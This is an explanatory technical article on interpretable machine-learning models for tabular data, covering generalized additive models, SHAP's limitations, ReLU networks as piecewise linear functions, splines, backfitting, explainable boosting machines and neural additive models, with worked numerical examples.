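# Generalized additive models and piecewise linear networks as interpretable alternatives to deep networks

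## What it means to build interpretability into a model

Generalized additive models and piecewise linear networks are machine-learning models whose form lets a person read how the inputs produce a prediction. They are alternatives to deep neural networks, which pass the inputs through many layers of computation, and to large ensembles of decision trees. Deep networks and large ensembles can predict very well, but they are black boxes because nobody can follow the arithmetic from inputs to prediction.

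Readable models do best on tabular data, where each row is a case (a patient, a loan applicant) and each column is a feature of that case. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, point out that columns have no natural order, unlike the pixels of an image. Swapping two columns loses no information, so a model can handle each one separately without missing a spatial pattern. Unlike a pixel, each column also means something by itself, such as age or number of past strokes.

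### Explaining afterwards, or restricting beforehand

Suppose a bank must tell an applicant why a model rejected their loan application. The bank can train whatever model predicts best and then use a second method to explain the output, which is called post-hoc explanation. Or it can restrict the form of the model before training so that the model's calculation is itself the explanation.

In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) distinguish predictive accuracy, which is how well the model captures the data, from descriptive accuracy, which is how well the explanation captures the model. A post-hoc method does not change predictive accuracy, but its explanation may describe the model inaccurately. A restricted model removes most of that risk and may predict less well, though researchers disagree about how often.

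The best-known post-hoc method is SHAP, which splits a single prediction into a baseline, the model's average prediction, plus a contribution from each feature (*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, 2026). A feature's contribution is the change in the expected prediction when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features' values could become known.

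*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The model has two features, each 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the model returns 1 regardless of the second. If the first is 0, the model returns −1/2 when the second is 0 and 3/2 when the second is 1. When both features are 1, the prediction is therefore 1, while the average prediction over all four inputs is 3/4.

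- Fixing the first feature before the second moves the expectation from 3/4 to 1, a change of +1/4. Fixing it after the second moves the expectation from 5/4 to 1, a change of −1/4. The contribution is the average of the two, which is 0.
- Fixing the second feature first moves the expectation from 3/4 to 5/4. Fixing it last moves nothing. The contribution is 1/4.

So SHAP gives zero to the feature that determines the prediction and the entire score to a feature that could not have changed it. Létoffé and colleagues treat this as a flaw in SHAP's definition and propose another scoring rule. Zero is the correct average of two opposite effects, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know what would have changed the decision.

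The arithmetic above was exact, but exact SHAP values take too much computation for a deep network with many features, so the usual software estimates them from a sample of background rows. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran such estimates on the same trained model and the same applicant. In one case from a German credit dataset, the first run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the second ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. On a larger credit dataset, the top feature differed in 42.9% of the paired runs for one neural model with random sampling. On two small datasets, however, the same kind of model kept its top feature in about 96–97% of runs. Tree ensembles avoid the sampling noise because a fast exact algorithm exists for them, but they still have the averaging problem.

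*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that an explanation that always matched a black box would make the black box unnecessary, and that any other explanation is sometimes wrong. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, without indicating which ones. It can also match the model's predictions by using variables that the model doesn't use. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear approximation that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race, so an approximation can depend on race even if the original never uses it.

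An exact account of what a model computes can still be wrong about the world. One additive model treated asthma as protective against death from pneumonia, because the asthmatic patients in its data had received more aggressive care. The curve showed exactly what the model computed, but the medical conclusion it implied was backwards.

### The additive model

The additive model is the simplest restricted form that still allows curves:

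$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = b_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_D(x_D)$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, $\mathbb{E}[y]$ is its expected value for a case with features $x_1$ to $x_D$, and $b_0$ is a constant. Each $f_j$ is a shape function, the curve that gives feature $j$'s contribution at each of its values. The link function $g$ relates the sum to the prediction. When the outcome is a quantity such as a house price, $g$ is usually the identity, so the sum is the prediction. When the outcome is yes or no, $\mathbb{E}[y]$ is the probability $p$ of a yes, and $g$ is usually the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. If every $f_j$ is a straight line, the log-odds version is ordinary logistic regression.

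Here is one prediction worked through, with invented numbers. The model estimates the chance that an applicant defaults on a loan.

| Term | Applicant's value | Contribution (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −2.0 |
| Income | 30,000 a year | +0.4 |
| Credit history | 12 years | −0.7 |
| Missed payments | 2 | +1.3 |
| Sum | | −1.0 |

The logistic function, which is the inverse of the link, turns the sum into a probability of $p = 1/(1+e^{1.0}) \approx 0.27$. The constant alone would give $1/(1+e^{2.0}) \approx 0.12$, so the applicant is riskier than the baseline, and the table shows that the missed payments are the reason.

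The contributions add only on the log-odds scale. The +1.3 for missed payments multiplies the odds of default by $e^{1.3}$, about 3.7, for every applicant. It raises this applicant's probability of default from 9% to 27%, but it would raise the probability from 88% to 96% for someone whose other terms already sum to +2.0. The height of a curve therefore can't be read as a change in percentage points.

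In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) build each shape function from a small neural network. They describe each resulting curve as a lookup table, where a user finds the feature's value, reads off its contribution, and adds it to the others. They also shift every curve so that its average over the training data is zero, and the model's constant sets the overall level. A positive contribution then means "above the baseline", and a user can delete a curve without biasing the predictions. They stress that the plotted curves exactly describe how the model predicts.

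SHAP agrees with an additive model when the score is a sum of single-feature functions and SHAP fills in each unknown feature independently of the known ones. Fixing feature $j$ then changes the expected score by $f_j(x_j)$ minus the average of $f_j$, regardless of which features were fixed before it, so averaging over the orders gives the same value. If SHAP is computed on the log-odds scale with the training data as background, this value is the height of the centred curve at $x_j$, which the reader can already get from the additive model itself.

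### Piecewise linear functions and ReLU units

A piecewise linear function consists of straight segments that meet at break points. With two or more features, the segments become flat pieces that meet along boundaries. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that "piecewise affine" would be the more precise term, since a piece need not pass through zero.

Deep networks produce piecewise linear functions through a very common component, the rectified linear unit (ReLU). A ReLU computes $z$, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs $\max(0, z)$, which is $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. With one feature $x$, the unit $\max(0, x-3)$ has two linear pieces with a break at $x = 3$. It stays at zero until $x$ reaches 3 and then rises by one for each unit of $x$.

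Adding a few units gives a line with several breaks. Take

$$h(x) = 2\max(0, x-1) - 3\max(0, x-3) + \max(0, x-5)$$

| Range of $x$ | Units that are on | $h(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | none | 0 |
| 1 to 3 | first | $2x - 2$ |
| 3 to 5 | first and second | $7 - x$ |
| above 5 | all three | 2 |

The line is flat, rises to 4, falls to 2 and then goes flat again. Each unit adds one point where the slope changes, and the unit's weight sets the size of that change. Within each row of the table, the same units stay active, so the function is a single linear formula.

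*Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, a 2016 paper, proves that every ReLU network, whatever its depth, computes a piecewise linear function, and that every continuous piecewise linear function can be computed by some ReLU network. A ReLU network can therefore be described exactly by its linear pieces. For a single feature, a function with $p$ pieces needs at most $p$ units in one hidden layer.

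### Three approaches and their price

The first approach is to sum one curve per feature, as in the equation above. The whole model then fits on a page or two of plots, but it leaves out interactions, which are effects that depend on two or more features jointly. In the two-feature model of Létoffé and colleagues, switching the second feature from 0 to 1 moves the output by 2 when the first feature is 0 and by 0 when it is 1. In an additive model, that switch must move the score by the same amount whatever the first feature is, so no pair of curves can reproduce their model. Seet and colleagues observe that most real relationships among several variables are not plain sums of this kind. The usual remedy is to add functions of selected pairs of features, which adds more plots to read.

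The second approach starts from a trained ReLU network and rewrites it as the linear models it already consists of. *Representing Piecewise Linear Functions by Functions with Small Arity* (2023) illustrates a small two-feature network as a weighted sum of three ReLU units plus a constant. An even smaller one, with two units and invented weights, is enough to try the rewriting on:

$$3\max(x_1+2x_2-1,\,0) - 2\max(x_1-4,\,0) + 5$$

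At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the first unit is on and the second is off. Dropping the second and multiplying out the rest leaves $3x_1 + 6x_2 + 2$, which gives the network's exact output for every input with the same units on. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) introduced a software toolkit that does this for full-sized networks. Features can still interact, because the slope for one feature can change when another crosses a boundary. The model as a whole is harder to read, because a network may have a great many regions, each with its own coefficients. *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (2021) rates ReLU networks with few active weights at four stars for reading one prediction and two and a half for reading the whole model. These ratings are the paper's own judgments and were not based on a user study, but the gap is in the expected direction. Merging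 similar regions leaves fewer formulas to read, but the result is a simpler model than the trained network.

The third approach trains a readable part and a deep network together and adds their outputs. Because the network can learn whatever the readable part cannot express, this hybrid keeps the most flexibility, but it also explains the least, since part of every score comes from a black box. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish models that people can understand in full from models they can understand in part, and prefer the former for most tabular problems. If both parts of a hybrid receive the same features, adding any curve to the readable part and subtracting it inside the network leaves the predictions unchanged, so the visible curve may be a poor guide to the feature's total effect.

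### What "interpretable" can mean

All three approaches are called interpretable, but the word has several meanings. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three.

In the strictest sense, a model is interpretable if a person can simulate all of it, working from the inputs and parameters through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. Murdoch and colleagues cite a list of seven if-then rules for predicting stroke, fitted to records of 12,586 patients, which a doctor can apply without a computer. The three-feature loan model above is also simple enough to simulate, but an additive model with a hundred curves is not. Lipton disputes the common view that linear models and decision trees are inherently readable, since a big enough one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

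A weaker sense, decomposability, requires only that a person can understand each input, parameter and calculation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) counts additive models as decomposable because a reader can inspect each curve separately, even when the fitting was elaborate. The inputs must also be meaningful, so even a clear curve for an anonymous or heavily engineered feature explains little. Lipton adds that a feature's fitted effect can change with the other features in the model. For example, the association between flu risk and vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

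Lipton's third sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns training. Fitting a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, while deep learning offers no such guarantee. An additive model made of neural networks fails this test, even though its finished curves are exact. Billa and colleagues use the same term to mean that people can inspect the route from input to output, and they count nearest-neighbour methods as transparent in this sense. Lipton's definition is more useful for additive models, because two fits that predict equally well can have different curves.

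### Measuring accuracy

Comparisons between readable models and black boxes mostly use three metrics. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual values. Lower is better, and squaring gives large errors extra weight. Some papers report its square root, which is in the same units as the outcome. R-squared is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the outcome, so it is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always predicting the average.

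AUC needs the most care to interpret. Rudin and colleagues describe a medical example in which many obvious cases inflated the AUC, so the model looked better than it would on the patients doctors were unsure about. AUC can also refer to different curves. Agarwal and colleagues use it for the area under the precision-recall curve, whose value under random guessing is the share of positive cases, so their figures are not comparable with ROC AUCs from other papers.

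## Fitting an additive model with splines, boosted trees or neural networks

The additive equation specifies how the contributions combine but not the shape functions themselves, so the modeler must choose what kind of curve each $f_j$ can be and how to estimate it from data. Most software uses smooth splines, step functions built from small decision trees, or small neural networks. These methods differ in which shapes they produce easily, how long they take to train, and how well they work as part of a larger model.

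### Splines and the roughness penalty

Hastie and Tibshirani (1986) introduced the model class in *Generalized Additive Models* and built their method on scatterplot smoothers, which draw a curve through data points. Their default smoother fits a straight line to the neighbours of each point and uses the line's height at that point as the curve's value. They note that other smoothers should do as well or better but need more computation. Splines later became the usual choice.

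A cubic spline is a chain of cubic polynomials that join smoothly at points known as knots. Software usually writes it as a weighted sum of fixed basis functions:

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k\, b_k(x)$$

In the common B-spline version, each $b_k$ is a bump that is nonzero only over a short stretch of $x$, so its weight $\beta_k$ raises or lowers the curve there. Once the bumps are fixed, fitting the curve is ordinary linear regression on $K$ new columns. With few bumps the curve can hardly bend, but with enough of them it can pass through every data point and so fit the noise.

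A roughness penalty prevents that. Instead of minimising the squared error alone, the software minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda \int f''(x)^2\, dx$$

The second derivative $f''$ is the rate at which the slope changes, so the integral is zero for a straight line and large for a curve that wiggles. A larger constant $\lambda$ produces a smoother curve that fits the data less closely.

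For example, suppose $y$ is 0, 3 and 0 at $x$ = 0, 1 and 2. With $\lambda = 0$, the curve passes through all three points. With $\lambda = 1/9$, the best curve has heights 0.5, 2 and 0.5 at these values of $x$. With $\lambda = 1$, the heights are 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9. As $\lambda$ grows further, the curve approaches the least-squares line, which here is horizontal at height 1.

Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani (1989) note in *Linear Smoothers and Additive Models* that the curve follows the data where they are dense, because the misfit term dominates, and runs nearly straight where they are sparse, because the penalty dominates. A straight stretch at the edge of a spline plot may therefore come from the penalty rather than the data.

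They also prefer to control smoothness with the penalty rather than the number of knots. Without a penalty, the builder has to choose how many knots to use and where to put them, and it is hard to make the curve gradually smoother. Current packages often use both controls. Shankar and Cohen (2026) explain in *Genetic Generalized Additive Models* that the number of basis functions determines how curved the spline can be, and that a large $\lambda$ forces it towards a line whatever that number is.

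$\lambda$ is usually chosen by cross-validation rather than by training error, which is smallest when the curve passes through every point. For each candidate value, the software leaves out one case at a time, fits the curve to the rest, and records the squared error on the omitted case. The builder keeps the value with the lowest average error. Hastie and Tibshirani favour slightly smoother curves. Their smoother is controlled by the share of the data that counts as a point's neighbourhood, and they use a larger share than the best-scoring one if this raises the average error by less than 1%.

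### Backfitting

Backfitting extends a one-feature smoother to many features by updating one curve at a time. It starts with every curve at zero and the constant at the average outcome. For each feature $j$, it computes the partial residuals, which are the outcomes minus the constant and all the other current curves. It smooths these residuals against $x_j$, shifts the result to average zero, and uses it as the new $f_j$. It cycles through the features until the curves no longer change.

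An invented dataset of six flats is small enough for a hand calculation. Each flat's monthly rent is exactly 1,000 euros, plus 200 euros if it has a balcony and 400 euros if it is centrally located.

| Flat | Balcony | Central | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | 10 |
| 2 | no | no | 10 |
| 3 | no | yes | 14 |
| 4 | yes | no | 12 |
| 5 | yes | yes | 16 |
| 6 | yes | yes | 16 |

The average rent is 13. Each feature has only two values, so each curve is a pair of heights, and the smoother only needs to average the partial residuals within each group. The correct centred heights are −1 and +1 for the balcony and −2 and +2 for the location.

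| Step | Balcony (no / yes) | Central (no / yes) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Pass 1, balcony | −1.67 / +1.67 | 0 / 0 |
| Pass 1, location | −1.67 / +1.67 | −1.78 / +1.78 |
| Pass 2, balcony | −1.07 / +1.07 | −1.78 / +1.78 |
| Pass 2, location | −1.07 / +1.07 | −1.98 / +1.98 |
| Limit | −1 / +1 | −2 / +2 |

The first step overstates the balcony's effect. Flats with balconies cost 3.33 more on average, but two of the three are also central, so this difference includes part of the location's effect. The second pass removes most of this error because it subtracts the location's fitted curve before re-estimating the balcony's effect. Each further pass divides the remaining error by nine. If the two features were more strongly correlated, each pass would remove less of the error.

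Buja and colleagues show that backfitting is a case of the Gauss-Seidel method, a standard way to solve a system of linear equations by updating one block of unknowns at a time. They prove that it always converges for a class of smoothers that includes cubic smoothing splines, as long as the amount of smoothing stays fixed. SAS's *Backfitting and Local Scoring Algorithms* notes that any regression-type method, not only splines, can be used for the fitting at each step.

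For a yes-or-no outcome, the sum of the curves is a log-odds score, and nobody observes log-odds directly. Hastie and Tibshirani's answer, local scoring, replaces the outcome with a working value on the log-odds scale. If the current score for a case is $\eta$ and the corresponding probability is $p$, the working value is

$$z = \eta + \frac{y - p}{p(1-p)}$$

with weight $p(1-p)$. The loan applicant of the previous section had a score of −1.0 and a default probability of 0.27. If that applicant did default, $z$ is 2.72, and if not, it is −2.37. The algorithm backfits the curves to these working values, recomputes $\eta$, $p$ and $z$ from the new curves, and repeats until the fit stops improving. Ortega-Fernandez and Sestelo (2026), in *neuralGAM*, write out both loops in full for an R package that puts a neural network where the spline would go.

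### Boosted trees: the explainable boosting machine

Like backfitting, the explainable boosting machine (EBM) fits one feature at a time to the residuals. It uses tiny decision trees and takes very small steps. Backfitting relearns each curve from scratch on every pass, as *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) points out, whereas boosting adds to the existing curve.

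1. The software divides each feature's range into bins. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, give the usual cap as 255 or 511 bins per feature.
2. It starts from a constant and computes the residuals. For a yes-or-no outcome, a case's residual is $y - p$, the outcome minus the current probability.
3. It fits a tree to the residuals using the first feature alone. The tree is typically one or two levels deep, so it has between two and four flat steps.
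4. It multiplies the tree's output by a small learning rate, adds the result to that feature's shape function, and updates the residuals.
5. It moves on to the next feature, returns to the first after the last, and continues for many rounds.

Ordinary gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost and similar packages, builds each tree from whatever features reduce the error most, so one tree can combine several features. The restriction in step 3 keeps the EBM additive. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) notes that each boosting step therefore modifies only one readable component of the model.

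It also lets the software throw the trees away at the end. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), which applies an EBM to sideways ground movement in earthquakes, notes that after $k$ rounds each feature has $k$ trees, and that these add up to a single shape function because they all depend on the same feature. Three invented trees for "missed payments" show the collapse:

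| Missed payments | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 (split at 1) | −0.10 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Tree 2 (split at 2) | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Tree 3 (split at 1) | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Sum | −0.17 | +0.18 | +0.38 | +0.38 |

Only the bottom row is kept, as a lookup table, and it would be the same length with three thousand trees. According to *Explainable Boosting Machine*, the documentation page for the method in the open-source package InterpretML, these tables make EBMs among the fastest models to run, although they are somewhat slower to train than comparable methods.

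EBMs also use bagging, in which the software refits the model on resampled versions of the data and averages the results. Bagging makes most tree models harder to read, but an EBM stays just as readable because the average of several lookup tables is another lookup table.

#### Why the features take turns

According to InterpretML, the rotation and the low learning rate together make the order of the features unimportant and reduce the problems that correlated features cause.

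If the first tree on each feature made the whole correction at once for the six flats, the balcony's heights would be ±1.67 when the balcony was fitted first and ±0.89 when the location was. With a learning rate of 0.1, the balcony's first step is 0.167 if it is fitted first and 0.159 if it is fitted second. Because the features alternate in small steps, little of their shared effect is assigned to one before the other is updated.

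The difference is clearer with near-duplicate features. If two columns are identical, backfitting with simple averages assigns the entire effect to whichever comes first and leaves the other's curve flat. Ordinary boosting can do much the same if one column predicts very slightly better, since it may choose that column every time. Boosting that rotates through the features splits the effect 53 to 47 at a learning rate of 0.1, and almost exactly in half at 0.01. All of these models predict equally well, so comparing their accuracy doesn't reveal how the choice of algorithm affects the curves. When the effect is split, someone who reads only one of the two curves will underestimate what the shared information contributes.

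The sharing of effects between the two features also takes time to settle. After ten rounds at a learning rate of 0.1, the flats' heights are ±0.90 for the balcony and ±1.37 for the location, compared with final values of ±1 and ±2. The balcony has reached 90% of its final height and the location only 69%, because the balcony's term still includes part of the location's effect. If training stops there, the plots will overstate the balcony's importance relative to location.

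#### Error bars for the curves

A standard EBM computes its error bars by refitting on resampled data and measuring the spread of the results. Fang and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation and has only a heuristic justification. Their algorithms keep a running average of all the trees so far instead of adding each new tree to a running sum. The averaged version converges to a known statistical estimator, from which they derive a confidence interval for each curve. Once the data are binned, the computation needed for an interval does not grow with the number of rows. Averaging shrinks the curves, so two of their three algorithms scale them back up. Their guarantees apply to these variants and not to the EBM in the standard package.

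### Neural additive models

The neural additive model (NAM) of Agarwal and colleagues uses a small subnetwork for each feature instead of a lookup table. Gradient descent trains all the subnetworks together rather than one feature at a time. After training, the modeler plots each subnetwork's output over the range of its feature.

The design had to handle jumps, which real shape functions often have. In Agarwal and colleagues' model of California house prices, the curve for longitude changes sharply around San Francisco and Los Angeles. A ReLU network can closely approximate a jump because it can compute any piecewise linear function, but training tends to find smooth functions. To demonstrate this, they took 100 evenly spaced values of a single feature, assigned each a random probability, and used it to draw 100 yes-or-no labels. A network with 1,024 ordinary ReLU units, trained for 10,000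 passes through the data, still produced a fairly smooth curve.

Their remedy is the exp-centred (ExU) unit:

$$h(x) = f\big(e^{w}(x - b)\big)$$

The unit's position is $b$, and its slope is $e^w$ instead of $w$. A slope of about 55 requires a weight of about 55 in an ordinary unit, but only $w = 4$ in an ExU unit. For $f$, Agarwal and colleagues use a ReLU whose output is capped at a fixed value. With a cap of 1 and $w = 4$, the unit rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of about 0.018, less than a hundredth of a feature range from −1 to 1. They also start training with $w$ around 3 or 4, so the initial curve is already jagged. With these units, the network followed the random probabilities closely.

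That experiment measured the ability to fit noise, which also makes the networks prone to overfitting. Agarwal and colleagues therefore regularise heavily, mainly with dropout, which switches off a random fraction of the hidden units at each training step. For patient age in a hospital dataset, the individual networks left after dropout gave very jagged curves, but the output of the whole subnetwork was much smoother. They also train an ensemble of between 2 and 100 networks and plot every member as a faint line. The lines coincide where the data determine the curve and fan out elsewhere, usually because there are few cases.

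The 2021 results compare the NAM with linear models and EBMs. The AUCs are areas under the precision-recall curve, and RMSE is the root mean squared error.

| Model | Intensive-care deaths (AUC) | Card fraud (AUC) | House prices (RMSE) | Credit scores (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic or linear regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| NAM | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| EBM | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |

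Allowing curves helped a great deal on three of the four datasets. Fitting the curves with networks instead of trees made no clear difference, since every gap between the NAM and the EBM was smaller than the standard deviation of the EBM's results across the five test folds.

#### Back to ordinary ReLU units

The ExU unit did not last as the default choice, and some of the evidence against it is in the original paper. On the intensive-care data, ExU units gave jumpier curves than ordinary units but a similar AUC, about 0.829, so the extra jumps did not improve the predictions. According to a footnote, ordinary ReLU networks could also fit the random probabilities if each training step used the whole dataset instead of a small batch, so the obstacle was the training procedure and can be overcome without ExU units.

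Later papers were less favourable to ExU units. According to Zhang, Martinelli and John, Bouchiat and colleagues found in 2024 that ordinary ReLU units appear to perform better in practice. Ortega-Fernandez and Sestelo name overfitting from sharp activation functions as a weakness of NAMs. ReLU subnetworks are the sensible starting point for a new NAM. ExU units are worth trying if there is reason to expect a real jump and the ReLU curve smooths it out.

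### Cheaper and differently built neural versions

One subnetwork per feature becomes expensive when there are many features. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) introduced a design in which all features share one network. The shared network turns any single value into a set of basis outputs $h_1, \dots, h_B$, and each feature has its own weights for combining them:

$$f_j(x_j) = \sum_{k=1}^{B} a_{jk}\, h_k(x_j)$$

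This has the same form as the spline equation, except that the basis functions are learned rather than fixed in advance. Only the number of weights $a_{jk}$ grows with the number of features.

Whether a neural basis model has fewer parameters than a NAM depends on the data. *Gaussian Process Neural Additive Models* (Zhang, Barr and Paisley, 2024) reports 262,000 parameters for a NAM and 68,000 for a neural basis model on credit data with 39 features. On a dataset with five features, the neural basis model had 63,000 and the NAM 32,000, because the shared network is bigger than any one NAM subnetwork. The paper's own model, GP-NAM, does not train the basis. It passes each feature through about 100 fixed cosine functions and learns only the weights, which makes it closer to a penalised spline than to a deep network, despite its name. It has 3,901 parameters on the credit data. Its fitting problem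 is convex, so the result does not depend on the random starting point, whereas a NAM's does.

*NODE-GAM* (Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg, 2021) adapts an existing network of "soft" decision trees, whose splits are gradual enough for gradient descent to adjust. Each tree at first splits on a weighted mixture of features, which sharpens during training until the tree uses exactly one. A gate allows one tree to feed another only if both use the same feature. The finished network is therefore additive, but it can still produce sharp steps, as an EBM does. It also needs only one training run, whereas a NAM ensemble may need dozens.

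The trees for one feature are scattered across the layers of the network, so Chang and colleagues recover its curve from the model's predictions. They take two cases that are identical except for feature $j$ and subtract the predicted scores. The other terms cancel, leaving the difference between $f_j$ at the two values. Repeating this over all the values of the feature traces the whole curve. This method works for any additive model, so it is also a convenient way to check plots from unfamiliar software.

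IGANN, a 2023 model by Kraus and colleagues, starts with a linear effect for every feature and then uses boosting to add small, shallow networks, according to Ortega-Fernandez and Sestelo. If a feature's true effect is linear, IGANN can leave it that way, whereas a NAM has to learn the line from a random starting curve.

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network places a learned one-variable function on each connection and adds the results at each unit, so a single layer with one output is an additive model. With several layers, the later functions receive sums that combine several features, so the features can interact and one curve per feature no longer describes the model.

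### Curves from a single forward pass

All of these methods fit the shape functions to a dataset by correcting them repeatedly. *GAMformer* (Mueller, Siems and colleagues, 2024) instead produces them all in one pass through a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, which takes the entire training table as input. GAMformer is a tabular foundation model, a large network trained once on many tables and then applied to new ones without further training.

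The software sorts each feature into 64 bins that hold roughly equal numbers of rows. Twelve layers alternate between comparing features and comparing rows. A final component outputs a height for each bin, for every feature and class. Prediction works as in an EBM. Mueller and colleagues considered having the transformer output the weights of a NAM instead, but chose bins because they represent sudden jumps more naturally.

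Mueller and colleagues pretrain the transformer only on synthetic tables, which they generate from random causal graphs and random smooth functions. For each table, the transformer produces curves from some of the rows, and training reduces the error of those curves on the remaining rows. The trained model has 50.8 million parameters, and users have no settings to tune when fitting single-feature curves. The paper's February 2026 revision reports accuracy comparable to that of other leading additive models on classification benchmarks.

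The computation GAMformer needs to estimate the curves grows with the square of the number of rows and of the number of features. The pretraining tables had at most 10 features, and Mueller and colleagues describe using more as problematic. The experiments in the first version cover only classification, with up to 10 classes. The finished model is as readable as an EBM, but GAMformer fails Lipton's test of algorithmic transparency because nobody can follow how the transformer produced the curves from the table.

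### Smooth curves, jumps and noise

The methods differ most visibly in how they fit a sudden change. Suppose a feature has no effect up to 5 and an effect of 1 from 6 onwards. The table shows ten invented noisy observations and four ways of fitting them.

| Value of the feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
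| Observed (= fit without smoothing) | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Average over 3 neighbouring values | 0.05 | 0.07 | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| Average over 9 neighbouring values | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Tree with one split | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

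Averaging over nine values oversmooths. Only the step from 5 to 6 matters, but the plot shows a steady ramp, and a reader would conclude that every unit of the feature adds a little. The error is easy to miss because the ramp looks plausible. A case at 4, for example, receives 0.39 although its true effect is zero.

The unsmoothed fit has the opposite fault. It finds the jump but also zigzags on either side of it for no apparent reason. Averaging over three values is a compromise that keeps the flat stretches but blurs the jump over two or three values. The one-split tree fits this effect exactly, which is why boosted trees suit features with thresholds, such as a laboratory value at which doctors start treatment. If the true effect were a straight line, the tree would fit worst, because it would turn the line into steps.

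Shankar and Cohen show a likely case of overfitting in real data. Their baseline model of California house prices gave each feature a spline with up to 25 basis functions. In one run, its curve for the age of the houses was wiggly, and they suggest that it may have been fitting noise. A search over simpler models dropped that feature. In the same run, the most accurate model from the search had a test error of 0.655, against 0.667 for the baseline, but the search also changed other curves, so the improvement can't be attributed to dropping the age of the houses alone.

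The best way to tell a real jump from noise is to plot the curve from several resamples or ensemble members, with the density of the data underneath. Jumps caused by noise move from one resample to the next, and noise is worst where there are few cases. A jump that stays in the same place in a dense region is a stable feature of the dataset, though it may still have a mundane cause, such as a change in how the data were recorded.

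Some researchers restrict the curves more than any of these methods do. *BAM* (2026) limits each function to a compact formula because free-form curves can be difficult to interpret on their own. In *FlagGAM*, Zhao and Welsch (2026) build the curves from a few rules simple enough for a clinician to say aloud. For each numerical feature in a classification task, the method keeps at most one low and one high cutoff. In data on a liver disease, one rule flags bilirubin of at least 5.94 mg/dL. Of the 62 patients it flagged, 58.1% were in the most advanced stage, compared with 35.0% overall. On six datasets, the method's AUC was 0.003 to 0.017 lower than that of an EBM without interactions.

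### Data size, training time and larger models

Additive models need less data than their flexibility suggests, because each curve depends on only one feature. Fang and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of their averaged EBMs shrinks in proportion to $p\,n^{-2/3}$, where $p$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of rows. Eight times as much data cuts the error to a quarter, and the exponent does not depend on $p$. The proof assumes that the true relationship is additive and has no jumps.

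The choice of method matters little on medium-sized data. Chang and colleagues compared splines, EBMs and NODE-GAM on eight datasets with 6,000 to 300,000 rows, and the differences were often smaller than the variation between test folds. On six larger datasets, NODE-GAM did consistently better than the EBM, by up to 7%. They attribute this gain to training in small batches on graphics processors, which avoids processing the whole dataset at each step.

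On the five-feature dataset, Zhang, Barr and Paisley measured 5.5 seconds per pass through the data for a NAM, 3.5 for a neural basis model, 0.25 for NODE-GAM, and 0.05 for both an EBM and GP-NAM. These times are hard to compare fairly because the methods need different numbers of passes, and the NAM and the neural basis model ran on a GPU while GP-NAM ran on a CPU. The NAM's time also has to be multiplied by the size of the ensemble. The NAM is clearly the slow option at this scale, although none of these times is prohibitive.

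The strongest reason to choose a neural version is that the task requires something boosted trees cannot do. Gradient descent can train a NAM as part of a larger model or for several outcomes at once. Agarwal and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no major boosted-tree package offered such multitask training. Their version gives each feature several subnetworks, and each task learns its own weighted sum of them. This lets tasks share what they have in common, which helps most when data are scarce, and the reader still sees one curve per feature and task. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) describes a smaller model for several outputs, with one curve per feature and a separate weight for each output. Each feature's curve then has the same shape for every output, and only its height and sign can differ.

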